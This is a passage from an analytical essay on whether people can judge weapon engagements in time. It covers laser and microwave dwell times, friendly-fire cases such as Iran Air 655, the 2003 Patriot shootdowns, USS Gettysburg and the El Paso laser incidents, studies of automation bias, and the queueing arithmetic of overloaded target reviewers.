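Published dwell times are similar. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Counter-Directed Energy Weapons* gives five to ten seconds as a general rule for a "hard kill," which physically destroys the target. In Popular Science's *What it's like to fire Raytheon's powerful anti-drone laser*, a reporter needed 15 seconds to melt a quadcopter's rotor arm with a 10 kW laser. Laser Wars' *How to Counter a Laser Weapon* describes a study of a 100 kW laser used against four types of drone. The study rated three destroyed after a few seconds, and the fourth survived only because it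 was so far away.

The value of F is harder to establish. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Experimental Design of a UCAV-Based High-Energy Laser Weapon*, about a laser carried by an unmanned aircraft, reports that 85 kW on target for 6 seconds would melt an aluminum surface. It also gives an irradiance of 11 MJ/m², but irradiance is power per area and megajoules measure energy. The unit is probably a misprint for megawatts, since 85 kW on a spot 10 cm across is about 11 MW/m². If so, F is about 6.5 kJ/cm² for this surface, and the 50 kW laser in the example would need 17 seconds per target and stop only three targets a minute. If the printed unit is right, F is 1.1 kJ/cm² and the burn takes about 3 seconds.

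A more distant target takes longer to burn because the beam spreads. With the same optics, a spot at twice the distance is at best twice as wide and has four times the area, so the 5-second burn becomes 21 seconds. Turbulent air makes the beam wander or break up, and smoke scatters it. The beam also heats the air, which defocuses the beam (thermal blooming). A stronger beam heats the air more, so doubling the power doesn't always halve the dwell time.

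A high-power microwave weapon sends out pulses of radio energy that induce currents in a target's wiring and chips, making them malfunction or burn out. Unlike a laser, it doesn't have to heat a spot on the target, and its beam can be wide enough to cover many drones at once. Epirus, an American company, reported that its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 drones simultaneously in a test in August 2025. Microwave weapons are therefore roughly instant, although they work only at short range. But a wide beam can also disable a friendly drone flying among the hostile ones, and the effect is too quick to stop partway, so whoever fires has to know beforehand what else is in the beam.

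### What the defender gains

A laser's dwell time replaces the interceptor's flight time in the decision-window formula. A laser therefore lets the defender decide later only if it burns through the target faster than an interceptor would reach it. If the burn takes 5 seconds and the interceptor flies at 1 km/s, the two times are equal at a range of 5 km. At shorter ranges, the interceptor lets the defender decide later.

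The choice of weapon hardly matters against slow targets, because almost all of the time to decide comes from the target's low speed. Suppose a drone flies at 50 meters per second, the base detects it 3 km away, and the defender has to stop it at 500 meters. The drone takes 50 seconds to cover the 2.5 km between those points. The defender has 45 seconds to decide with a laser, 49.5 with an interceptor, and practically the full 50 with a microwave weapon.

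If twenty drones arrive together, one laser needs 140 seconds to destroy them all at 7 seconds each, but they cover the distance in 50 seconds. The laser would stop about seven. If an operator added 3 seconds of checking between targets, it would stop about five. The operator could avoid most of that loss by checking the next drone while the laser burns the current one, but this calculation doesn't show how many drones one person can check this way.

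Lasers of this size would not help against the hypersonic missile in Emil Michael's story, even if no human had to approve the shot. A glider moving at 2 km/s crosses the last 5 km in 2.5 seconds, half the time the laser needs for its burn, and designers build gliders to survive intense heat.

A laser does have one advantage for human judgment, because the operator can stop it partway. AeroVironment makes LOCUST, the laser that the US Army uses on the Mexican border, and its *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026) explains that the system can switch its beam on or off in fractions of a second. If an operator recognizes a friendly drone 2 seconds into a 5-second burn and stops, the drone has received 40% of the energy needed to destroy it and may well keep flying. Many missiles can't be stopped after launch. The Popular Science reporter held down the trigger for all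 15 seconds, so he was in effect approving the attack throughout. Still, a 5-second burn gives an operator very little time to notice a mistake.

### What the target can do

The side under attack is in a worse position because no signal of the shot can reach it before the beam does. A laser sensor can react only once the beam arrives, so the crew's warning time is the dwell time minus the time the sensor takes to detect the beam. Militaries preparing for peer conflict have to plan for this. Johnson (2023), in the *Journal of Directed Energy*, lists Chinese and Russian laser systems among the threats to naval forces, including China's Silent Hunter and Russia's Peresvet.

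Cameras and eyes are much more vulnerable than metal. A beam that needs 5 seconds to burn through an airframe can dazzle or damage a sensor in a small fraction of a second. Ciccone's statement that lasers disable targets in milliseconds may be true of a camera, but it understates the time needed to burn through an airframe by a factor of a thousand or more.

Only automatic protection can act that quickly, such as a shutter that closes over a lens or smoke that a vehicle releases to scatter the beam. Even these are too slow against a microwave pulse, so the electronics need shielding beforehand. Shielding and shutters endanger no one, and smoke rarely does, so a commander can let software control the shutters and smoke without giving up any judgment about whom to kill.

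Firing back does need that judgment, and it is usually less urgent. Once a laser has destroyed an aircraft's camera, firing back within a second won't repair it. Speed matters if the same laser is about to burn a second aircraft. Even then, that aircraft can sometimes fly out of the laser's line of sight while someone checks whether the truck carrying the laser is parked beside an apartment building.

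The most worrying case is probably a laser attack that blinds missile-warning satellites. A government might take it as the start of a nuclear strike and feel that it had to respond immediately. But any missiles that followed would still need 20 minutes or more to travel between continents, and ground radars could detect them on the way. The attack would make that time much more frightening and leave the government less certain about what was happening.

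### How operators and machines share the work

The laser on the Mexican border is the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL), a 20 kW version of LOCUST mounted on a vehicle. Its tracking system keeps the beam on the target, but an operator has to press the fire button. According to AeroVironment, the system then checks, among other things, that it has a proper lock on the target, that its parts are working safely, and that the beam isn't pointing into a protected zone. If any check fails, the laser stays off. The command system, which combines radar with aircraft transponder signals, can also block the shot.

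A human is in the loop, but the machine can also block the human's decision to fire, which reverses the usual arrangement. This makes sense here because software can compare the beam's direction with the positions of all known aircraft far faster than an operator could.

AeroVironment has an interest in presenting its laser as safe, but a government test supports part of its account. In March 2026, evaluators at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether the laser would hold its fire. Colonel Scott McLellan of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said of the laser that "you almost have to force it to fire." He described one episode, reported in DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026), in which the laser shut down unexpectedly while tracking a target. The testers found that it had picked up a signal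 within about one degree of its line of aim, from an airliner that was approaching Albuquerque and was far out of the laser's reach.

Other countries and services are fielding lasers too:

- **Iron Beam.** Israel has deployed its first operational system, as Trimble, in *U.S. Army Releases Performance Details As Laser Weapons Enter Service*, noted.
- **HELIOS.** This US Navy laser has about twice the 30 kW of the one that the Navy put aboard the USS *Ponce* in 2014, according to Developments Today's *Directed Energy Arrives on the High Seas*. It reportedly shot down four drones in a test at sea.
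- **DragonFire.** The British defense ministry announced in November 2025 that its laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h. At that speed a drone covers 900 meters during a 5-second burn.

These results are evidence that lasers can hit drones, and at useful speeds. They don't settle how much of the work the operators did.

The strongest official claim of autonomy comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who watched a Golden Dome test at White Sands in June 2026. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes him as saying that a system there "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats. In the same statement he praised the soldiers working with the technology, but he didn't say whether any of them approved each shot. A weapon can track and aim autonomously while a person still decides whether it fires.

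### Clearing a shot in advance

A beam that misses its target keeps going. In the Popular Science demonstration, the target drone flew below the horizon so that land would absorb any stray light. AeroVironment argues that its beam converges on the target and then spreads, losing about 90% of its intensity within a few hundred meters.

At White Sands, testers fired the laser at a Boeing 767 fuselage for up to 8 seconds from the weapon's maximum effective range. A task force spokesperson said this caused no structural damage, but the task force didn't release the results. DefenseScoop noted that it was unclear whether the test covered all of an airliner's systems.

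Satellites need separate protection because a laser pointed upward could damage their sensors. The US military's Laser Clearinghouse compares planned firings with satellite orbits and tells operators when they must not fire in a given direction.

Officials can decide hours or days before an attack which aircraft, places and satellites to protect. The weapon then applies those decisions in a fraction of a second when somebody presses the button. This doesn't slow the shot, but it protects only what the officials knew to include.

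### Two mistakes on the Texas border

In February 2026, American agencies fired the AMP-HEL laser at the wrong objects twice in about two weeks. In one case, Customs and Border Protection had borrowed the laser from the Pentagon and fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, at what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. A US official told NPR that the target appears to have been a mylar party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026).

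Late on February 10, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civilian air safety, closed the airspace over the city up to 18,000 feet. The closure was meant to last ten days, but the agency lifted it after about eight hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

Accounts of the episode conflict. The Trump administration blamed an incursion by a cartel drone. *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, said the laser had hit nothing. But Demirjian's New York Times report, *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*, and DefenseScoop both identified the target as a metallic balloon, so that version is probably right.

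On February 26, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used the laser to shoot down a drone that seemed threatening. The drone belonged to CBP, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. The FAA closed more airspace, though this time commercial flights continued.

The speed of light had little to do with either mistake. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAA and Pentagon officials had planned to meet on February 20 to discuss the laser's risks, but the Pentagon wanted to use it sooner. The Wikipedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures* cites New York Times reporting that an FAA lawyer had warned officials for several days that the agency would close the airspace if the uncoordinated tests continued. At Fort Hancock,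 one message before takeoff could have supplied the missing information that CBP had a drone in the air.

Having a person in the loop did not prevent either mistake. The automated checks didn't help, because none of the ones AeroVironment lists covers who owns a drone or whether the object is a drone. A fully autonomous laser with the same information could easily have made the same mistakes.

Most officials and legislators also blamed poor coordination. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that leaders of the Pentagon, the FAA and the Department of Homeland Security had acknowledged serious failures between their agencies. But Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said he did not think communication had caused the trouble in El Paso.

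The agencies also disagreed about what federal law required. The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA before using such weapons, but Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon nominee, told senators that this did not mean getting the FAA's approval. He said 14 months of coordination had preceded the El Paso incident. Senator Tammy Duckworth responded in a letter to three inspectors general that the same law requires a joint risk assessment first (Duckworth 2026). The FAA said the Pentagon had never given it the data to complete one.

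The FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement on April 10, after the White Sands tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), the Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to provide the text, and the FAA did not immediately respond to a request for it. Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026) found no sign that the agreement clarified who has the final say over a shot where the military, CBP and the FAA have overlapping authority. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still seeking an official report on the El Paso closure, according to Lopez's *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (2026).

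The Army began using the laser against suspected cartel drones on August 25 and destroyed 11 in ten days. Officials told CBS News that they now coordinate regularly with the FAA (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). They also acknowledged that the reported 75% fall in drone activity might have other causes, such as operators changing their routes (Ryan, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, 2026). In the worked example, a single laser would face 11 drones in a minute and a half, while an enemy jammed the radios its crew would use to ask whose drones they were.

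## What a person can judge in a few seconds

The second premise of the argument about peer conflict is that moral judgment needs more time than the weapons allow. This premise doesn't distinguish time to think from time to find out facts. More seconds would have helped the soldiers at Fort Hancock only if somebody had used them to ask whose drone it was. Investigators have reconstructed several mistaken shootdowns in enough detail to tell the two kinds of time apart.

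### Four acts inside one decision

An officer who approves an engagement within seconds may only be reacting to a signal. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and somewhat longer if they have to choose between buttons.

A person can recognize a familiar pattern in less than a second. In a 1996 experiment published in *Nature*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each contained an animal. The participants were right about 94% of the time and usually answered within half a second. An experienced radar operator can probably do something similar with a track that is fast, low and coming from a known launch area.

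Checking an identification is slower, because the operator has to compare his first impression with a second source. On an American warship, he selects the track and sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. He may also have to agree with other ships on what the object is. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes a former destroyer captain who called this hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" once missiles and drones are in the air too.

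The last act is weighing civilian harm against military gain. Suppose p is the probability that an approaching object is hostile, C is the number of civilians a shot would kill if it is not, and H is the number of people the defender expects to lose if it is hostile and he holds fire. If every death counts the same, firing costs (1 − p)C lives on average and holding fire costs pH. Firing is the less deadly choice only if

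p > C/(C + H)

An Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS *Stark* killed 37 sailors in 1987. A captain who expects a loss like that, and who may be looking at an airliner with 290 people aboard, should be at least 89% sure before he fires. If the object is a missile over open water, C is close to zero and even a modest suspicion is enough. The law of war is stricter than this formula, since it treats soldiers and civilians differently and requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. But a captain could work out the threshold in advance. In the last minute he would mostly have to estimate p by checking.

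### When more time improves a decision

On most tasks, people who answer faster make more mistakes. The usual explanation is that evidence is noisy and the mind adds it up over time. Suppose each look at a radar track takes two seconds and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. The majority answer is wrong about 22% of the time after three looks, 16% after five, and 10% after nine. The first four extra seconds remove eight points of error, while the last eight remove only six.

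This works only if the looks are independent. If all nine depend on one faulty transponder query, they are all wrong, and the operator becomes more confident but no more accurate.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf with some 290 people aboard. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. They arrived at this sequence, in Greenwich time and nautical miles:

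| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:43 | *Vincennes* opens fire on Iranian gunboats |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners share with fighters; the ship's radar detects it 47 miles away |
| 06:49–06:50 | The ship starts radio warnings; the crew picks up a momentary IFF signal that it associates with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | At 28 miles, the ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but asks for a warning first |
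| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet; the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | Last warning, at 15 to 16 miles; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | They hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided. General George Crist, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said the final window for deciding was less than a minute.

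In the last 20 to 30 seconds of that window, a sailor reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, then that it was diving toward the ship and gaining speed. It was climbing the whole time, as his own console would have shown. The officer Rogers relied on for air defense had the same figures in front of him but passed the report on without looking at them. Either man could have read the altitude in a few seconds. Crist attributed the mistake to stress, fatigue, and what psychologists call scenario fulfillment, in which a person convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject data that don't fit. Three other crew members backed the sailor's report, but investigators couldn't tell whether any of them had reached the conclusion independently.

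The crew was shorter on attention than on time. They were fighting small boats with a jammed gun while the ship heeled sharply in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he thought were the greater danger. The large screens in the command room couldn't show altitude as it changed.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for him and ignored his warnings, and he had very little time to resolve his doubts. Crist thought the false report of a dive "may have been pivotal." If Crowe was right, the shortage of time was much of the reason Rogers fired, and if Crist was right, a misread number was. Rogers had already held fire when the aircraft came within 20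 miles because it was giving off no radar signals, so he was still open to evidence, which favors Crist's view. But the aircraft was by then within range for the air-to-surface missiles that Iranian fighters could carry, and waiting was getting more dangerous.

The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles to the east. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before *Vincennes* fired. If so, a crew that was not in a gunfight had enough time to judge the aircraft correctly.

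The shootdown led the US Navy to start a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). As part of it, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues interviewed officers about air-defense incidents. They reported in a 1996 article in *Human Factors* that officers mostly recognized a situation by its features and then took the standard action, seldom comparing options. This is fast and usually works, but an officer who misreads the situation will take the wrong action just as quickly.

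TADMUS researchers also built a display that listed the evidence for and against each interpretation of a contact. Eight pairs of experienced officers worked through simulated encounters with and without the display. When they had it, they identified the dangerous contacts earlier and spent less time clarifying the situation. The sample is small, but the result suggests that designers can shorten the checking step and leave the decision with the officer. Crowe had recommended a similar change, which was for the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

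### The Patriot and the habit of trusting it

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria that the investigators considered too broad. The aircraft didn't answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) query, probably because its transponder had failed. The soldiers had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practiced on generic threats, with little training in spotting false alarms.

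The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. A few more seconds would have given the crew new evidence. The software had identified the aircraft, and the crew's training kept them from questioning the result.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to a ready state, but nobody ordered them to fire. The people involved didn't understand that, because the system was in automatic mode, it would fire when the launchers became ready.

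A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If it misclassified one in 1,000, 82% would be false. A soldier can't estimate these odds in one minute from a symbol on a screen, but his commanders could have told him the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles before his shift. The task force recommended giving operators more control over the system.

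Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, reproduced this kind of deference in two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Volunteers first saw pictures of civilians and of drone strike damage, so that they would take the task seriously. They then watched a rapid series of target images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, volunteers usually changed their answers. According to the university's summary, accuracy fell from about 70% for first answers to about 50% for final answers.

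The volunteers weren't soldiers. The researchers also designed the task to leave people unsure of what they had seen, which is when advice is most welcome. A larger study by Horowitz and Kahn in *International Studies Quarterly* (2024) found more varied results. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. So training can reduce automation bias, but a short introductory course might make it worse.

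### Red Sea crews and the 20-second intercept

From October 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. In *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, Stancy reports that the destroyer's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said a ballistic missile engagement took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. The ship carried out 51 engagements in six months. In one that lasted 10 hours, the crew shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles, according to the U.S. Navy. A gunner's mate said the crew had only trained for such a fight before then.

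Robertson credited pre-planned responses, which the crew had rehearsed until they were nearly instinctive. An officer aboard the destroyer *Mason* similarly says in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Reality Strikes, Readiness Prevails* that after the warning of an incoming missile, the sailors made their reports just as they had in drills.

These crews had far less time than Rogers and did much better, and the kind of target explains a lot of the difference. An officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen at a certain speed is easy to recognize, but that drones "just act like airplanes." A ballistic missile looks like nothing else and, like the one in Emil Michael's story, gives the crew little to weigh, so they can react as soon as they recognize it.

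Robertson's figure of nine seconds, which he gave to reporters, covers the whole engagement and doesn't separate the time taken by people from the time taken by computers. The crews faced easy judgments that they had prepared for over months, so the figure doesn't show that a person can make a difficult moral judgment in nine seconds.

### USS *Gettysburg*

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both crews survived. The ship directed air defense for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

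Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the sequence of events from the Navy's investigation, in Greenwich time. Link 16, the data network that shows ships and aircraft where friendly forces are, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Houthi forces answered American air strikes sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to air defense. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the ship fired one missile at each of two jets approaching the carrier, mistaking them for cruise missiles. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

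The equipment had been failing for weeks. The War Zone reports that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF system was faulty, and that the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the investigation came out. According to his unnamed sources, one operator had earlier received a correct IFF reply from the jet. Another recognized it by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but didn't insist. If these details are right, several people knew the jet was friendly, but that information never reached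 the man who needed it.

The Navy's official explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for subordinates who speak up persistently. The investigators also found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. According to Breaking Defense (2025), they also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. Yet one Navy officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that the IFF problem went beyond the cruisers. Another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

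The first shot looks like a misidentification that broken equipment caused and a poorly trained crew didn't correct. There doesn't appear to be a public record of how long the captain had to decide, but a real cruise missile would have left him little time. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the second shot, because the battle watch captain could have ordered a cease-fire after the first missile but let the whole minute pass, then several more, without doing so.

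### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case is the least clear. On the morning of March 2, 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which fired during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

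The "air defenses" were probably a pilot, not a missile battery on the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, also from unnamed sources, that one pilot fired three missiles. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and the Kuwaitis were on edge.

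*Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait and caused the confusion. Iran has an obvious interest in people believing the story, and nobody has confirmed it.

Without a timeline, we cannot know how long the pilot had to decide or what his instruments showed him. If he did fire three times at three aircraft, he probably held the same mistaken identification throughout, as the crew of *Vincennes* did. Blaming human speed or a machine would be guesswork.

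### Does hurry change moral judgment?

The people who fired in these cases had the facts wrong. None of the investigations describes someone who knew what he was shooting at but weighed the lives badly because he needed a few more seconds. This is partly because of which incidents are investigated this way. A misjudged strike on a lawful target in a crowded street raises harder questions about how to weigh lives than an air battle over the sea does.

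Psychologists have studied hurried moral judgment, mostly with invented dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Suter and Hertwig reported in *Cognition* in 2011 that, in some dilemmas, people who had to answer within eight seconds were less willing to sacrifice the one than people who had to think for three minutes. This result fitted a popular theory that people's first response follows a rule against killing and that counting lives takes deliberate effort.

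The finding has not held up well. Tinghög and colleagues (*PLOS ONE*, 2016) tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four such dilemmas. Neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed their judgments. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for a very quick answer and then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally chose to save the larger number had already chosen it in their first answer.

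A related claim, that hurried people are more generous, is also poorly supported. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more money to a common fund. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the experiment with about 3,600 people (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) and found a difference of less than half a percentage point. When they excluded everyone who missed the time limits, the difference was about 10 points. But this comparison isn't a fair test, because people who answer in time may differ from slower people in other ways.

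These results count against the second premise in its simplest form, since time pressure seems to have little effect on how people weigh a choice once they have the facts. They should not reassure a commander much, because the subjects were safe, rested and reading about strangers, and the experimenters told them exactly who would die under each choice. An officer has to estimate for himself how many people are in a house, and most of his time goes into establishing facts of this kind.

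### Whether the hurried person adds anything

A person who approves every alarm adds no judgment, whether he takes two seconds or two minutes. Critics doubt that reviewers in Gaza, who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, added any. Whether that doubt is justified depends on how often the reviewers changed the outcome and how often they were right to change it.

Suppose a machine raises 1,000 alarms, of which 980 are real missiles and 20 are friendly aircraft. Without a human reviewer, it fires on all 20 aircraft. A reviewer who catches half of these errors saves ten aircraft, but if he also blocks 1% of the shots at real missiles, he lets about ten missiles through. He may still be worth having, depending on what those missiles would hit. If haste or automation bias leads him to catch only two of the friendly aircraft, and he still blocks ten shots at real missiles, he is probably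 doing more harm than good.

Rogers's judgment was of some use, even though he finally made a terrible mistake. His ship had announced that it would fire at 20 miles, and a machine with that instruction would have fired at that range, up to two minutes before he did. He waited because a detail didn't fit. The aircraft kept climbing during the delay, and a correct reading of its altitude would have given him another reason to wait.

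A machine would not necessarily have spared the airliner, even though the Aegis computers recorded its altitude correctly and would not have mistaken its climb for a dive. The climb alone didn't show what the aircraft was, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. A machine would also have needed rules, and the standing guidance in the Gulf, which Crist later ordered changed, was to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." On *Gettysburg*, a machine that relied on the faulty IFF system could have fired just as the captain did, although one that received the jet's correct reply would have held its fire. In the Tornado case, the machine made the first mistake.

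Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws the opposite lesson from his own mistake. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all seemed to locate the enemy. He authorized fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concedes that software flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, but argues that people must keep the decision to fire in close ground combat. He is less worried about autonomous weapons at high altitude and over open ocean, which he considers uncluttered.

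He may be too relaxed about them, since the crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* both misidentified aircraft over the sea. Commercial air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf in 1988. The officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz about the Red Sea, some of whom were watching from afar, described sand in the air, false radar tracks and drones that are hard to tell from airplanes. The ballistic missiles there were easy to identify because nothing friendly resembled them.

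A fair comparison between crew and machine would use the same sensor recordings for both, faults included, and score decisions to hold fire as well as decisions to shoot. The recordings would have to include days like July 2, 1988, when the cruiser *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 near the same stretch of water without firing, because an investigation prompted by a shootdown leaves such days out.

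## When there are too many decisions for the people available

The captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had to judge one or two aircraft in very little time. A headquarters planning air strikes may have hours or days for each target and still fall behind, because targets reach its staff faster than they can check them. Whether the staff keep up depends far less on missile speed than on how many decisions arrive, how long each one takes and how many people share the work. A government can change these last three to some extent.

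### The arithmetic of a backlog

If λ decisions arrive per hour, each takes t hours of one person's attention, and c people share them, the load on the reviewers is

ρ = λt/c

At a load of 0.5, the reviewers are busy half the time. Above 1, the backlog grows for as long as targets keep arriving at that rate. Five reviewers who need 10 minutes per target can clear 30 an hour, so if 40 arrive each hour, 240 will be waiting after a day.

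A load just below 1 also causes long waits, because targets come in bunches and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is tρ/(1 − ρ), where t is the average review time and ρ is the load. If reviews take 10 minutes on average, that wait is 10 minutes at a load of 0.5, 90 minutes at 0.9, and more than three hours at 0.95. A mobile missile launcher may have driven off by then, so a staff that wants to be both careful and prompt needs reviewers with unscheduled time.

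Suppose a headquarters plans to strike 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, checking them takes about 5.6 person-hours, which one analyst could manage in a shift. At 10 minutes each, it takes 167 person-hours, or about seven reviewers working at any time. Filling one position around the clock takes about four people working ordinary weeks, so the headquarters needs roughly 30 reviewers, or 40 with some slack, and a large military could find that many.

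If forty drones arrive at a base within 60 seconds and an operator needs 5 seconds for each, the base has 200 seconds of work to do in one minute. It needs at least four operators, even if no two of them pick the same drone. At 8 seconds per drone it needs six operators, and 400 drones at 5 seconds each would take 34. All of them would have to be at their consoles when the attack began. Five seconds is enough to recognize a drone but rarely enough to ask whose it is. A saturation attack, one with more missiles or drones than the defense can handle at once, can therefore overwhelm the operators before the base runs out of ammunition.

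### Lucy and the conveyor belt

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argued in September 2024 that overloaded people would keep approving attacks but stop judging them. They compared an overloaded officer to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides the chocolates she can't wrap. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

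Hill and Gerras dispute the Pentagon's standard position that people working with AI will outperform either one alone. They argue that even if people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, a slow person in a fast system can make the combination worse. Each decision in a kill chain feeds the next, so one delay leaves everyone later in the chain working with old information.

An overloaded officer could ask for help, but his colleagues are overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras expect him to improvise, in one or more of these ways:

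- **Bundling.** He approves a group of recommendations in one decision, without knowing much about what is in it.
- **Deference.** He accepts each recommendation without the scrutiny that procedure requires.
- **Altered settings.** Without permission, he lowers the priority of some decisions, asks to see less information about each, or lets the machine handle more cases alone.

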